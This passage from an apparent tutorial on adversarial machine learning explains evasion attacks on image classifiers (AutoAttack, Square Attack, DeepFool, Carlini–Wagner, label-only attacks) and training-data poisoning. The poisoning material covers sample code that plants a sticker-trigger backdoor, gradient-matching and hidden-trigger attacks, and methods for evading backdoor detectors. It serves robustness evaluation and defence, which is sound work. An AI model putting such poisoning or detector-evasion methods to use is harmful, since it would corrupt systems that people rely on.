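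Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two attacks that work differently, so that a failure of one would be less likely to spoil the result. AutoAttack fixes nearly all the settings and runs:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, untargeted, for 100 steps.
- **APGD with targeted DLR**, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- **Targeted FAB**, a minimum-norm attack, also with nine wrong labels. It succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε.
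- **Square Attack**, a black-box attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

The nine target labels are the wrong classes that the model scores highest on the original image. Trying them one at a time helps because the wrong class that is easiest to reach may not be the one with the highest score. On a CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Xu, untargeted APGD with DLR left 49.40% accuracy even with five restarts, while the targeted version left 37.54%. Nine labels cover every possible error on CIFAR-10 but only a small fraction of those on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

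AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, so the accuracy it reports can be lower than the accuracy under each attack alone. It is slow, and some researchers shorten it. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a version with 40 steps per run and no FAB gave accuracies about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses the full version.

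### Square Attack

Square Attack uses no gradients, so misleading ones can't stop it. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the ℓ∞ version, it works by trial and error:

1. Add random vertical stripes to the image, one pixel wide, moving each colour channel up or down by ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set its change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε.
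3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the correct label's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

With AutoAttack's settings, the first squares cover about 80% of the image, or 29 pixels per side on a 32 × 32 image. The attack needs the model's class scores, not just its labels.

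Square-shaped changes work well against image classifiers because many of these networks scan a picture with small square filters. On a ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet, with ε = 0.05, Square Attack made the model misclassify every image it had first classified correctly, using 73 queries on average. A version that changed randomly scattered pixels instead of squares used 339 queries on average.

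Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST model was significantly resistant to ℓ2 changes, although they had trained it only against ℓ∞ changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested that claim using PGD and Square Attack with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. PGD left 69.2% accuracy after one run and 36.0% with 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Most of the apparent resistance came from gradient masking.

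### Re-testing published defences

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published or submitted papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Talluri (2026) overstates this result in *AUTO-ART* by putting the gap above 10 points "in most cases". For the one model where AutoAttack did not give a lower figure, the original paper reported a robust accuracy 0.03 points below AutoAttack's, using 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

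The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The output of the model by Xiao and colleagues jumps as the input changes, which makes its gradients a poor guide for attacks.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
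| Atzmon et al. | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Xiao et al. | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on the Xiao model, where FAB broke no images, but the weakest on the Mądry model. A tester who used only one of them could have badly misjudged at least one of these defences.

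AutoAttack also changed the ranking. Zhang and Xu had reported the highest accuracy of the 25 models tested at 8/255, but under AutoAttack their model's accuracy fell by 32 points, to below that of the older Mądry model. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which may partly explain small differences between the reported and AutoAttack scores but can't explain a drop this large.

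Croce and Hein also tested defences that add randomness to the model, using a modified AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients before each APGD step. All nine results were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### Where AutoAttack still overestimates robustness

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and their own paper contains a case where it was too weak. When they attacked the Xiao model again using Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, its accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half its accuracy under AutoAttack.

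AutoAttack seems more accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the BETA attack, which uses a different objective, gave about the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as AutoAttack. This agreement is some evidence that neither attack misses much, although both could miss the same adversarial examples. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 29 leading models from RobustBench with a loss based on the difference between the probabilities of the most probable wrong label and the correct label. They found the resulting attack stronger than other single attacks. Their main complaint about AutoAttack was that running it often takes longer than training the model.

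There is some evidence of larger errors elsewhere. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found combined attacks still overestimate the robustness of defences made of several networks. Talluri reports that the Margin Decomposition attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Margin Decomposition targets models where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls attacks in a poor direction. Neither account gives the size of the gap, so these findings show that AutoAttack misses errors but not how many.

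The best-documented problem involves diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes as well. The process is random and has many steps, so an attack needs accurate gradients through all of the steps and enough random samples to average. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure, a well-known purification defence, much further with closer approximations of these gradients.

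According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several later studies also found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such defences, and one found PGD with averaged gradients more effective. Talluri, summarising 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues, attributes the inflated scores to incorrect gradients and too few random samples. With both corrected, purification failed even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. Much of the error therefore came from how testers connected AutoAttack to the defence, and giving the attack full gradients, as in *AMRM-Pure*, should remove part of that error.

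Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes to an image that are hard for a purifier to remove. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced the accuracy of two purification defences on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than its ℓp distance from the original, so the result can't be used to correct an AutoAttack score at 8/255.

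## DeepFool and other attacks that seek the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack needs no perturbation budget, because it looks for the shortest change r that alters the model's label:

```
minimise    ‖r‖
subject to  label(x + r) ≠ label(x)
```

One run over a test set therefore estimates robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the attack finds changes of length 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 for four correctly classified images. The model withstands the attack on three of the four at ε = 0.3 and on one at ε = 1. As with other attacks, these estimates are upper bounds.

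### The distance to a straight boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case that has an exact answer. If a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks its label from the sign of f, the boundary between the two labels is flat. The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the shortest ℓ2 change that reaches it is

```
r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²
```

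In the toy classifier from the previous section, w is (3, 4), which has length 5, and f is 12 at the point (3, 2). The distance is 12/5 = 2.4, and the step is −(12/25) · (3, 4) = (−1.44, −1.92).

The smallest ℓ∞ change for the same point moved both inputs by 12/7, or about 1.71, while DeepFool's largest change to either input was 1.92. DeepFool's change was slightly smaller in the ℓ2 norm, at 2.4 compared with 2.42, so each change was the smallest only in its own norm.

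DeepFool's step ends at (1.56, 0.08), where f is exactly 0 and the two labels tie, so rounding could put the point on either side. DeepFool therefore multiplies the whole change by 1 + η, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used η = 0.02. In the toy example, this overshoot lengthens the change to 2.448 and brings f to −0.24, so the label changes.

### Several classes and curved boundaries

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each class boundary and steps towards the nearest. For a wrong class k, the estimate is the gap in logits between the current label and k, divided by how fast that gap can close:

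```
distance to class k ≈ |z_k − z_current| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_current‖
```

The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the current label has a logit of 10, class A has 8 and class B has 5. If the gap to A closes by 1 per unit of distance and the gap to B by 5, then A's boundary is 2 units away and B's is 1 unit away, so DeepFool steps towards B.

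In a deep network the boundaries are curved, and DeepFool handles this by repeating the calculation:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Treat every class boundary as flat and find the nearest one.
3. Step to where that boundary would be.
4. Repeat from the new image until the label changes, then apply the overshoot to the total change.

With two classes and one input variable, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For f(x) = x² − 1, starting from x = 3, the first three steps give 1.667, 1.133 and 1.008, which approach the boundary at 1 but never cross it. Increasing the total change by 2% after the third step moves x to 0.968, on the other side of the boundary.

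Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. Each round requires a gradient for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CleverHans version lets the user limit the number of classes and rounds, according to Papernot and colleagues. It offers no targeted attack.

An ℓ∞ version divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's length, and moves every input by the same amount. On the toy classifier, it gives the correct answer of 12/7. Foolbox has included both versions since its early releases.

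### How DeepFool can miss the smallest change

DeepFool is greedy. At each step it moves toward the boundary that looks nearest from the current point, and it doesn't go back to look for a closer one. When the boundary is curved, this can produce a much larger change than necessary. For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = 4 − x₁ − x₂², starting from (0, 0). The gradient there is (−1, 0), so a small change in x₂ appears to have no effect. DeepFool moves 4 units along x₁, reaches the boundary at (4, 0) and stops after the overshoot, although the boundary point (0, 2) is only 2 units from the start.

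The nearest boundary point is about (0.5, 1.87), which is 1.94 units from the start. DeepFool's perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary, so a tester who relied on it would overestimate the model's robustness at the starting point.

### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a classifier's robustness as the average relative size of the changes that DeepFool finds:

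```
ρ = average of ‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ over the test set
```

A larger ρ means the attack had to change the images more. For the toy point (3, 2), the ratio is 2.4/3.61, or about 0.67.

The researchers compared DeepFool with two older attacks on six networks. FGSM takes a single step, while the attack by Szegedy and colleagues solves a series of optimisation problems, usually with the L-BFGS algorithm. The table gives the average relative change for each attack and the time per image for the two slower ones. A dash means that the researchers gave no result.

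| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy et al. | DeepFool time | Szegedy et al. time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 s | over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | 0.51 s | – |
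| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | 0.80 s | – |

DeepFool found slightly smaller changes than the method of Szegedy and colleagues and was at least 30 times faster. That speed made it practical to measure the robustness of ImageNet networks. The paper describes the ImageNet changes as 1,000 times smaller than the images, but its averages are about 1/370 and 1/530 of the size of the images.

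The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage. The researchers gave FGSM a single ε for all images, the smallest that changed the label of 90% of them, so most images received a bigger change than they needed. They also measured the changes in ℓ2, although FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. When they compared the two attacks in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's changes were two to three times smaller than FGSM's, down from about four to five times smaller in ℓ2.

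The measure ρ divides by the size of the image, so the same change counts for more on a dark picture. This makes scores on MNIST's mostly black images hard to compare with scores on photographs. The measure also counts any change of label, even on images the model had already misclassified, and CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of its images before the attack.

The researchers also trained four of the networks for five more passes on altered images only. Training on DeepFool's images raised ρ by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. Training on FGSM's images sometimes lowered ρ, and it raised Network in Network's ordinary test error from 11.5% to 21.2%. The researchers suspected that FGSM's changes were too large, and tripling the size of DeepFool's changes also reduced the benefit. They used DeepFool to measure ρ, so the gains from training on its images might shrink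 under a stronger attack.

### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty with an adjustable weight

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack of 2016 avoids DeepFool's flat approximation. Its ℓ2 version combines the size of the change with a penalty for failing to fool the model:

```
minimise  ‖δ‖² + c · max(correct logit − largest wrong logit, −κ)
```

The weight c sets how much the penalty matters, and κ is the confidence setting, the lead that the wrong label must reach.

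On the toy classifier, f can be the correct label's lead. With κ = 0 and c = 0.5, the best trade-off is a change of length 1.25, which leaves f at 5.75, so the attack fails. Any c of at least 0.96 gives a change of length 2.4, which reaches the boundary. On a real network, the label stays the same if c is too small, and the change can be unnecessarily big if c is too large. The attack therefore searches for a suitable c, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

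Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) write in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the attack also uses the Adam optimiser, several starting points and a tanh function that keeps every pixel in range. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the optimiser can give the underlying variable any value and the pixel will stay between black and white.

The search for c makes the attack slow. Trying nine values of c with 1,000 steps each can take 9,000 gradient computations per image. The extra computation can find smaller changes. On one MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues found that DeepFool's median change was about 40% larger than Carlini–Wagner's, although DeepFool did better on their ImageNet networks.

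### Why a bare success transfers poorly

An example that barely crosses a surrogate model's decision boundary is a poor choice for attacking the target model, because the target's boundary is probably in a slightly different place.

Suppose the surrogate is the toy classifier, which computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the target computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4. DeepFool's example, with its overshoot, scores −0.24 on the surrogate and 0.76 on the target, so the target still labels it correctly. Carlini–Wagner with κ = 2 makes a change of length 2.8, and its example scores −2 on the surrogate and −1 on the target, so both misclassify it.

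It therefore makes sense for an attack meant to transfer to require the wrong class to outscore the others by a set margin, or to use the full perturbation budget when that budget is fixed. A low transfer rate for DeepFool's examples is weak evidence that the target is robust.

### Adjusting the size during the search

Later minimum-norm attacks dropped the slow search for c. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN, 2018) keeps the change at a chosen ℓ2 length and uses the gradient only to improve its direction. After each step, it shortens the change if the image already fools the model and lengthens it otherwise.

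Suppose DDN has found the right direction on the toy classifier, and its current change has a length of 3, which it adjusts by 5% at each step. The length falls to 2.85, 2.71, 2.57, 2.44 and 2.32. The last is too short to fool the classifier, so DDN raises the length to 2.44 and continues to move above and below the true distance of 2.4. It keeps the shortest change that worked.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN, 2021) extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Until FMN first fools the model, it estimates the distance to the boundary with a linear formula like DeepFool's. After that, it raises and lowers its limit on the size of the change, by smaller amounts as the search goes on. Both attacks need about one gradient per step, so a few hundred steps take far less computation than a long Carlini–Wagner search.

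ℓ0 is harder to minimise. Changing a pixel by 0.001 counts as much as changing it by 0.5, so the count has no useful gradient. The σ-zero attack (2024) replaces it with a smooth approximation:

```
sum over all values of  δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)
```

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.4 contributes 0.994, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and an unchanged value contributes 0. The gradient can now push small changes towards zero. The attack also sets changes below a threshold to exactly zero, raising the threshold when the image fools the model and lowering it when it doesn't.

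### Searching with only the label

Brendel and colleagues designed Boundary Attack for models that return only a label, as many online services do. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original:

1. Start with random noise or, for a targeted attack, any image of the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged.
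3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if it still fools the model, and otherwise discard it.

The attack also adjusts the size of its sideways steps according to how many stay on the wrong side of the boundary. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all steps in random directions should stay there. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attack takes smaller steps.

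Given enough queries, the attack found changes about as small as those found by DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. It also worked on two commercial models from Clarifai that recognised brands and celebrities. Like Square Attack, it is unaffected by misleading gradients.

Its weakness is waste. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, pointed out that Boundary Attack discards every step that returns to the correct label, although each one gives information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump uses those answers to estimate a gradient:

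1. Use a binary search between the original and an image with the wrong label to find a point almost on the boundary.
2. Query many tiny random changes around that point.
3. Add up the changes that keep the wrong label, subtract the ones that don't, and take the average as the direction to move in.
4. Step in that direction, then search back towards the original for a closer boundary point.

Around the boundary point (1.56, 0.08) of the toy classifier, small changes left or down give the wrong label, while small changes right or up give the correct one. Step 3 combines these four results into the direction (−1, −1). This is a rough but useful estimate of the best direction, (−3, −4), and more random queries improve it. The attack needs so many queries because an image has hundreds of thousands of values instead of two.

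According to *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack against several MNIST defences given the same number of queries. Chen and colleagues suggested HopSkipJump as a simple first test of a new defence.

### What label-only attacks cost

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, compared label-only attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average ℓ2 change for some of their untargeted attacks on the Inception-v4 network:

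| Attack | Extra help | 2,000 queries | 6,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 14.97 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 15.74 | 9.30 |
| QEBA | smaller search space | 16.54 | 5.82 | 3.66 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.62 | 3.05 |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the change was below about 16.4 for images of this size, a typical change of eight brightness levels per value. HopSkipJump's average fell below that threshold between 6,000 and 8,000 queries, but its targeted version still averaged 19.52 after 20,000 queries.

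Sign-OPT searches for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is nearest. It can test a slightly different direction with one query, because if the label is already wrong at the current distance, the boundary in that direction is closer. ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues designed, adds momentum to this search. It did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries in this test, but better in their targeted test and in both tests on a second network.

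The largest reductions in queries came from narrowing the search or using surrogate models. QEBA needs fewer queries than HopSkipJump because it searches among fewer kinds of change, such as smooth patterns. PARS-OPT adds gradients from surrogate models to ARS-OPT, which assumes that the attacker has models similar to the target. On CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% of images after 10,000 queries, compared with 30.7% for ARS-OPT.

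The largest comparison, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), had similar results. It put 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks into one code base and ran 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one model in one setting, including 630 with label-only attacks. The best label-only attack was CISA, which also uses a surrogate model. Attacks needed more queries for images far from the decision boundary, and newer networks such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

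BlackboxBench rated RayS the best label-only random search, even for targeted attacks. RayS flips the signs of blocks of pixel changes to find a shorter route to the boundary. But in the targeted ImageNet test in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), RayS never succeeded within 5,000 queries. Finding any route to one particular label out of 1,000 can use up all of those queries, so RayS's ranking probably depends heavily on the setting.

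Their own attack, GuidedRay, begins with a picture of the target class. It rotates, crops or otherwise alters the picture, notes whether each pixel is brighter or darker than in the original, and uses one query to test the resulting direction. Once a direction works, it refines it with RayS's method. Yuan and colleagues counted the share of 1,000 correctly classified images that each attack moved to the target label within an ℓ∞ budget:

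| Data and ε | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

Most attacks failed on ImageNet even though the budget allows changes of up to 51 brightness levels per pixel, which people can easily see. GuidedRay's success rate there rose to 77.4% when it had 30 pictures of the target class instead of one. GuidedRay's developers ran the comparison themselves, as ARS-OPT's did, so the method's advantage needs independent confirmation.

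HopSkipJump's success rate against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network rose only from 0.9% at 500 queries to 1.2% at 5,000, while GuidedRay's reached 5.7%. This suggests that a failed HopSkipJump run is weak evidence of robustness.

These attacks can be fast even when a service limits the rate of queries. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests per minute, so 10,000 queries would have taken less than six minutes. The attacker still has to pay for every query, and a service can look for thousands of nearly identical images from the same account.

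## Poisoning and backdoor attacks

A tester can score an evasion attack as soon as it finishes, because the attack doesn't change the model. A poisoning attack only produces training data, so the tester has to train a model on that data to find out whether the attack worked, and train again for every new setting or random seed.

In ART, the `poison` method of most attacks returns altered examples and their labels, and leaves the remaining steps to the user. This shortened example plants a backdoor that makes a model assign one chosen class to any picture with a small sticker on it. The labels are one-hot rows.

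```
backdoor = PoisoningAttackBackdoor(add_sticker)   # user's own function
x_bad, y_bad = backdoor.poison(x_train[chosen], y=target, broadcast=True)
x_train[chosen], y_train[chosen] = x_bad, y_bad
classifier.fit(x_train, y_train)                  # starts untrained

clean = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1)
clean_accuracy = (clean == y_test.argmax(axis=1)).mean()
x_trig, _ = backdoor.poison(x_other, y=target, broadcast=True)
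triggered = classifier.predict(x_trig).argmax(axis=1)
success_rate = (triggered == target.argmax()).mean()
```

The code measures clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images, and it matters to the attacker because a drop would make the model's owner suspicious. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. `x_other` contains test images from every class except the target, since an image already in the target class would count as a success even if the sticker had no effect. Some attacks aim at particular images instead of using a trigger, and their success rate is the share of those images that receive the attacker's chosen label.

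### What a poisoning rate counts

A 1% poisoning rate on a training set of 50,000 images usually means 500 altered images, but some researchers count poison as a share of one class, so the percentage is clear only if its base is stated. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which they described as 5% of the chosen label and which make up 0.5% of the whole training set.

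Poisoning percentages in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) can refer to the target class or the whole training set, depending on the attack. According to ART's *art.attacks.poisoning*, the clean-label backdoor attack poisons 33% of the target class by default, which on CIFAR-10 is 1,650 images, or 3.3% of the training set. The gradient-matching attack's percentage applies to the whole training set, so a setting of 33% would poison 16,500 images.

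### Lowering general accuracy

The oldest attack in ART's poisoning module, by Biggio and colleagues, makes a support vector machine (SVM) worse at its job. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attacker adds a training point with the wrong label and moves it to where it does the most damage:

```
maximise over x_bad   validation loss of the SVM trained on D + (x_bad, y_bad)
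```

D is the original training data. At each step, the attack computes how moving the point would change the retrained model's loss on validation data, then moves it in the direction that raises the loss. This requires the trained SVM, its training data and some validation data. ART's version accepts only scikit-learn's SVM classifier, and its `eps` setting is a stopping threshold for the loss, not a perturbation budget. A simpler method is label flipping, which SecML-Torch's *Poisoning Attacks* tutorial demonstrates on another library.

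Attacks of this kind lower accuracy, so an owner with trustworthy test data can easily notice them. ART's Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) defence trains with and without suspicious examples and rejects those that reduce accuracy by an unusual amount. A related defence compares data from different sources, such as individual devices. Neither defence helps much against a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

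### Triggers with changed labels

The standard backdoor attack, BadNets, dates from 2017. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reproduced it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, using pictures of stop signs. They added an image of a sticky note to some of the signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained model classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with a note as speed limits.

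The attacker needs to control some training images and their labels, but doesn't need to see the model. Tran and colleagues sometimes used a single coloured pixel as the trigger. With 250 poisoned images, their models still classified 92–93% of clean images correctly, the same as without poison, and assigned about 90% of triggered images to the attacker's class. The attack also works on models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% of the training data poisoned.

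The attack can fail if there is too little poison for the model to learn the trigger. Chen and colleagues couldn't plant their road-sign backdoor when poison made up 10% or less of the target class. Anyone who looks through the training data may also notice stop signs labelled as speed limits.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Clean-label attacks avoid suspicious labels by altering only the images. Adding a trigger, such as a sticker, to correctly labelled speed-limit signs would teach a model little about the trigger, because the model can recognise the signs without it. Turner and colleagues' 2018 attack therefore makes images from the target class harder to recognise, altering each one to raise a surrogate model's loss before adding the trigger. The trigger becomes the easiest clue to the label, so the model learns to rely on it.

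This attacker can alter images but not labels, and needs a surrogate model similar to the victim's. The attack's weakness is that people can easily see changes as large as ART's default ε of 0.3, which is about 77 of 255 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1.

Saha and colleagues (2019) kept the trigger out of the training images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Their attack slightly alters an image from the target class until a surrogate network's internal features for it resemble those for an image from another class with the trigger on it. The attacker reveals the trigger only when using the backdoor. The attack depends on the victim's network computing features similar to the surrogate's.

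### Feature collision

Feature collision, published by Shafahi and colleagues in 2018, makes a model misclassify one particular test image that the attacker never alters. The attacker starts from a base image of the class that the model should wrongly choose, and solves:

```
minimise  ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²  +  β · ‖x − b‖²
```

Here f gives a network's internal features, t is the target image, b is the base image and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the base. The poison keeps the base image's correct label. A model that learns to give the poison that label will probably give the target the same label, because the two images have nearly the same features.

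Suppose f computes a single feature, x₁ + 20x₂. The base image is (0, 0), whose feature is 0, and the target is (10, 0), whose feature is 10. With β = 1, the best poison is about (0.025, 0.4975). It is about 0.5 away from the base, but its feature is 9.975, almost the same as the target's.

If the victim's network computes x₁ + x₂ instead, the target's feature is still 10 but the poison's is only about 0.52, so they no longer collide. Feature collision therefore works best when the victim reuses a network that the attacker knows and retrains only its last layer. Bullseye Polytope, which ART also includes, is meant to be less fragile. It surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons and uses several surrogate networks.

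### Gradient matching

Gradient matching, also known as Witches' Brew (2020), aims at models that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker wants training to make a target image more likely to receive a wrong label, but can't put the mislabelled target in the training data. Instead, the attack alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the model's parameters in the same direction:

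```
minimise    1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)
subject to  each image's ℓ∞ change ≤ ε
```

The vector g_target is the gradient of the loss for the target image with the wrong label, taken with respect to the model's parameters. The vector g_poison is the combined gradient for the poisoned images with their correct labels. If the two point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the objective is 0.

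The attacker computes these gradients on a surrogate, so they may no longer match on a different network or later in training. ART tries up to eight restarts to find good poison. Sleeper Agent extends the method to backdoors with a trigger, and can retrain the surrogate during the attack to update the gradients. Both attacks are also in Armory, an evaluation framework. Its documentation page, *Poisoning* (2022), lists them alongside trigger backdoors with changed and unchanged labels.

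### Finding poison in the training data

Activation clustering looks for two groups of images with the same label but different activity in the network's last hidden layer. A genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticky note may receive the same label for different reasons, and the difference should show in that layer. Chen and colleagues' method works like this:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
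2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, and separate the images by label.
3. Compress each set of activations to about ten numbers per image, then split each class into two clusters with the k-means algorithm.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and then classify the removed images. For one poisoned MNIST class, the new model assigned 90% of these images to their true class and 1% to the class they were labeled as in the training data. Comparing cluster sizes is faster but less reliable. When 15% of a class was poisoned, its clusters split 15/85, while clean classes split from about 50/50 to 30/70.

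On MNIST with 10% poison, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Giving the poisoned images their true labels and training on them for 14 more epochs (passes through the data) repaired a model, while retraining from scratch took 80 epochs. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes both the detector and this repair method. Its *art.defences.detector.poison* documentation describes an option that marks the smaller of the two clusters as poison. This would flag legitimate images in every clean class, so a user should check a flagged cluster before deleting it.

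The spectral signatures method detects poisoned images using the direction in which the features of a class vary most. For each label, Tran and colleagues subtract the average feature vector, find this direction with singular value decomposition, and score each image by its squared distance along it. They remove the highest-scoring images and retrain the model. If they expect 250 poisons, they remove 375 images, so they lose 125 clean images even if they catch every poison. Triggered images fooled the retrained models at a rate within one percentage point of the rate for models trained on clean data.

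The method needs a wide gap between the poison and the clean images. Tran and colleagues proved that it works if

```
‖clean mean − poison mean‖²  ≥  6σ² / p
```

where p is the share of poison in the class and σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, a gap of about 11σ is enough. With 1%, the guarantee requires about 24σ. The user also has to estimate p. ART's default is 33%, and under the published rule of removing 1.5 times the expected amount, that would delete almost half of each class.

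Both detectors assume that the poison is a minority of its class and that its features differ from those of clean images. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on data with 100 hidden-trigger poisons among 800 images. They specified which class contained the poison and let the defence flag 135 images, but it found none of the poisons in most class pairs and almost half of the poisons in the best case. The features of the poison and the target class overlapped too much.

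Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, attacked the same assumption more directly. Their adversarial embedding attack trains a second network to tell poisoned features from clean ones, and trains the main model to produce features that the second network can't tell apart. ART includes the attack, and its documentation for activation clustering refers users to their paper for the defence's limitations. *PiDAn* (2022) used ART's version, with 5% poison, to test a new detector. However, the attack requires control of the training process, and Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering for an attacker who only supplies data.

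### Checking a trained model and its inputs

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a trained model. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to almost any image. If nine labels each need a pattern of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only nine pixels, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor, and the recovered pattern can help to remove it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation for `art.defences.transformer.poisoning` describes a search of up to 1,000 steps for a pattern with 99% success, and a `mitigate` method that repairs the model. The documented return type is a Keras model, so PyTorch users may need another implementation.

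Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, relies on the backdoor having a small trigger that works on many images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested it and two other detectors on poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets backdoors but missed successful ones from Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input while the model is in use. It blends the input with several other images and measures how much the predictions vary. If the predictions for an ordinary image's blends are spread evenly over ten classes, their entropy is 3.3 bits. If the input has a trigger that survives the blending, every blend may receive the same label, which gives an entropy of 0. STRIP rejects inputs with unusually low entropy but leaves the backdoor in the model. ART uses 20 blended images by default.

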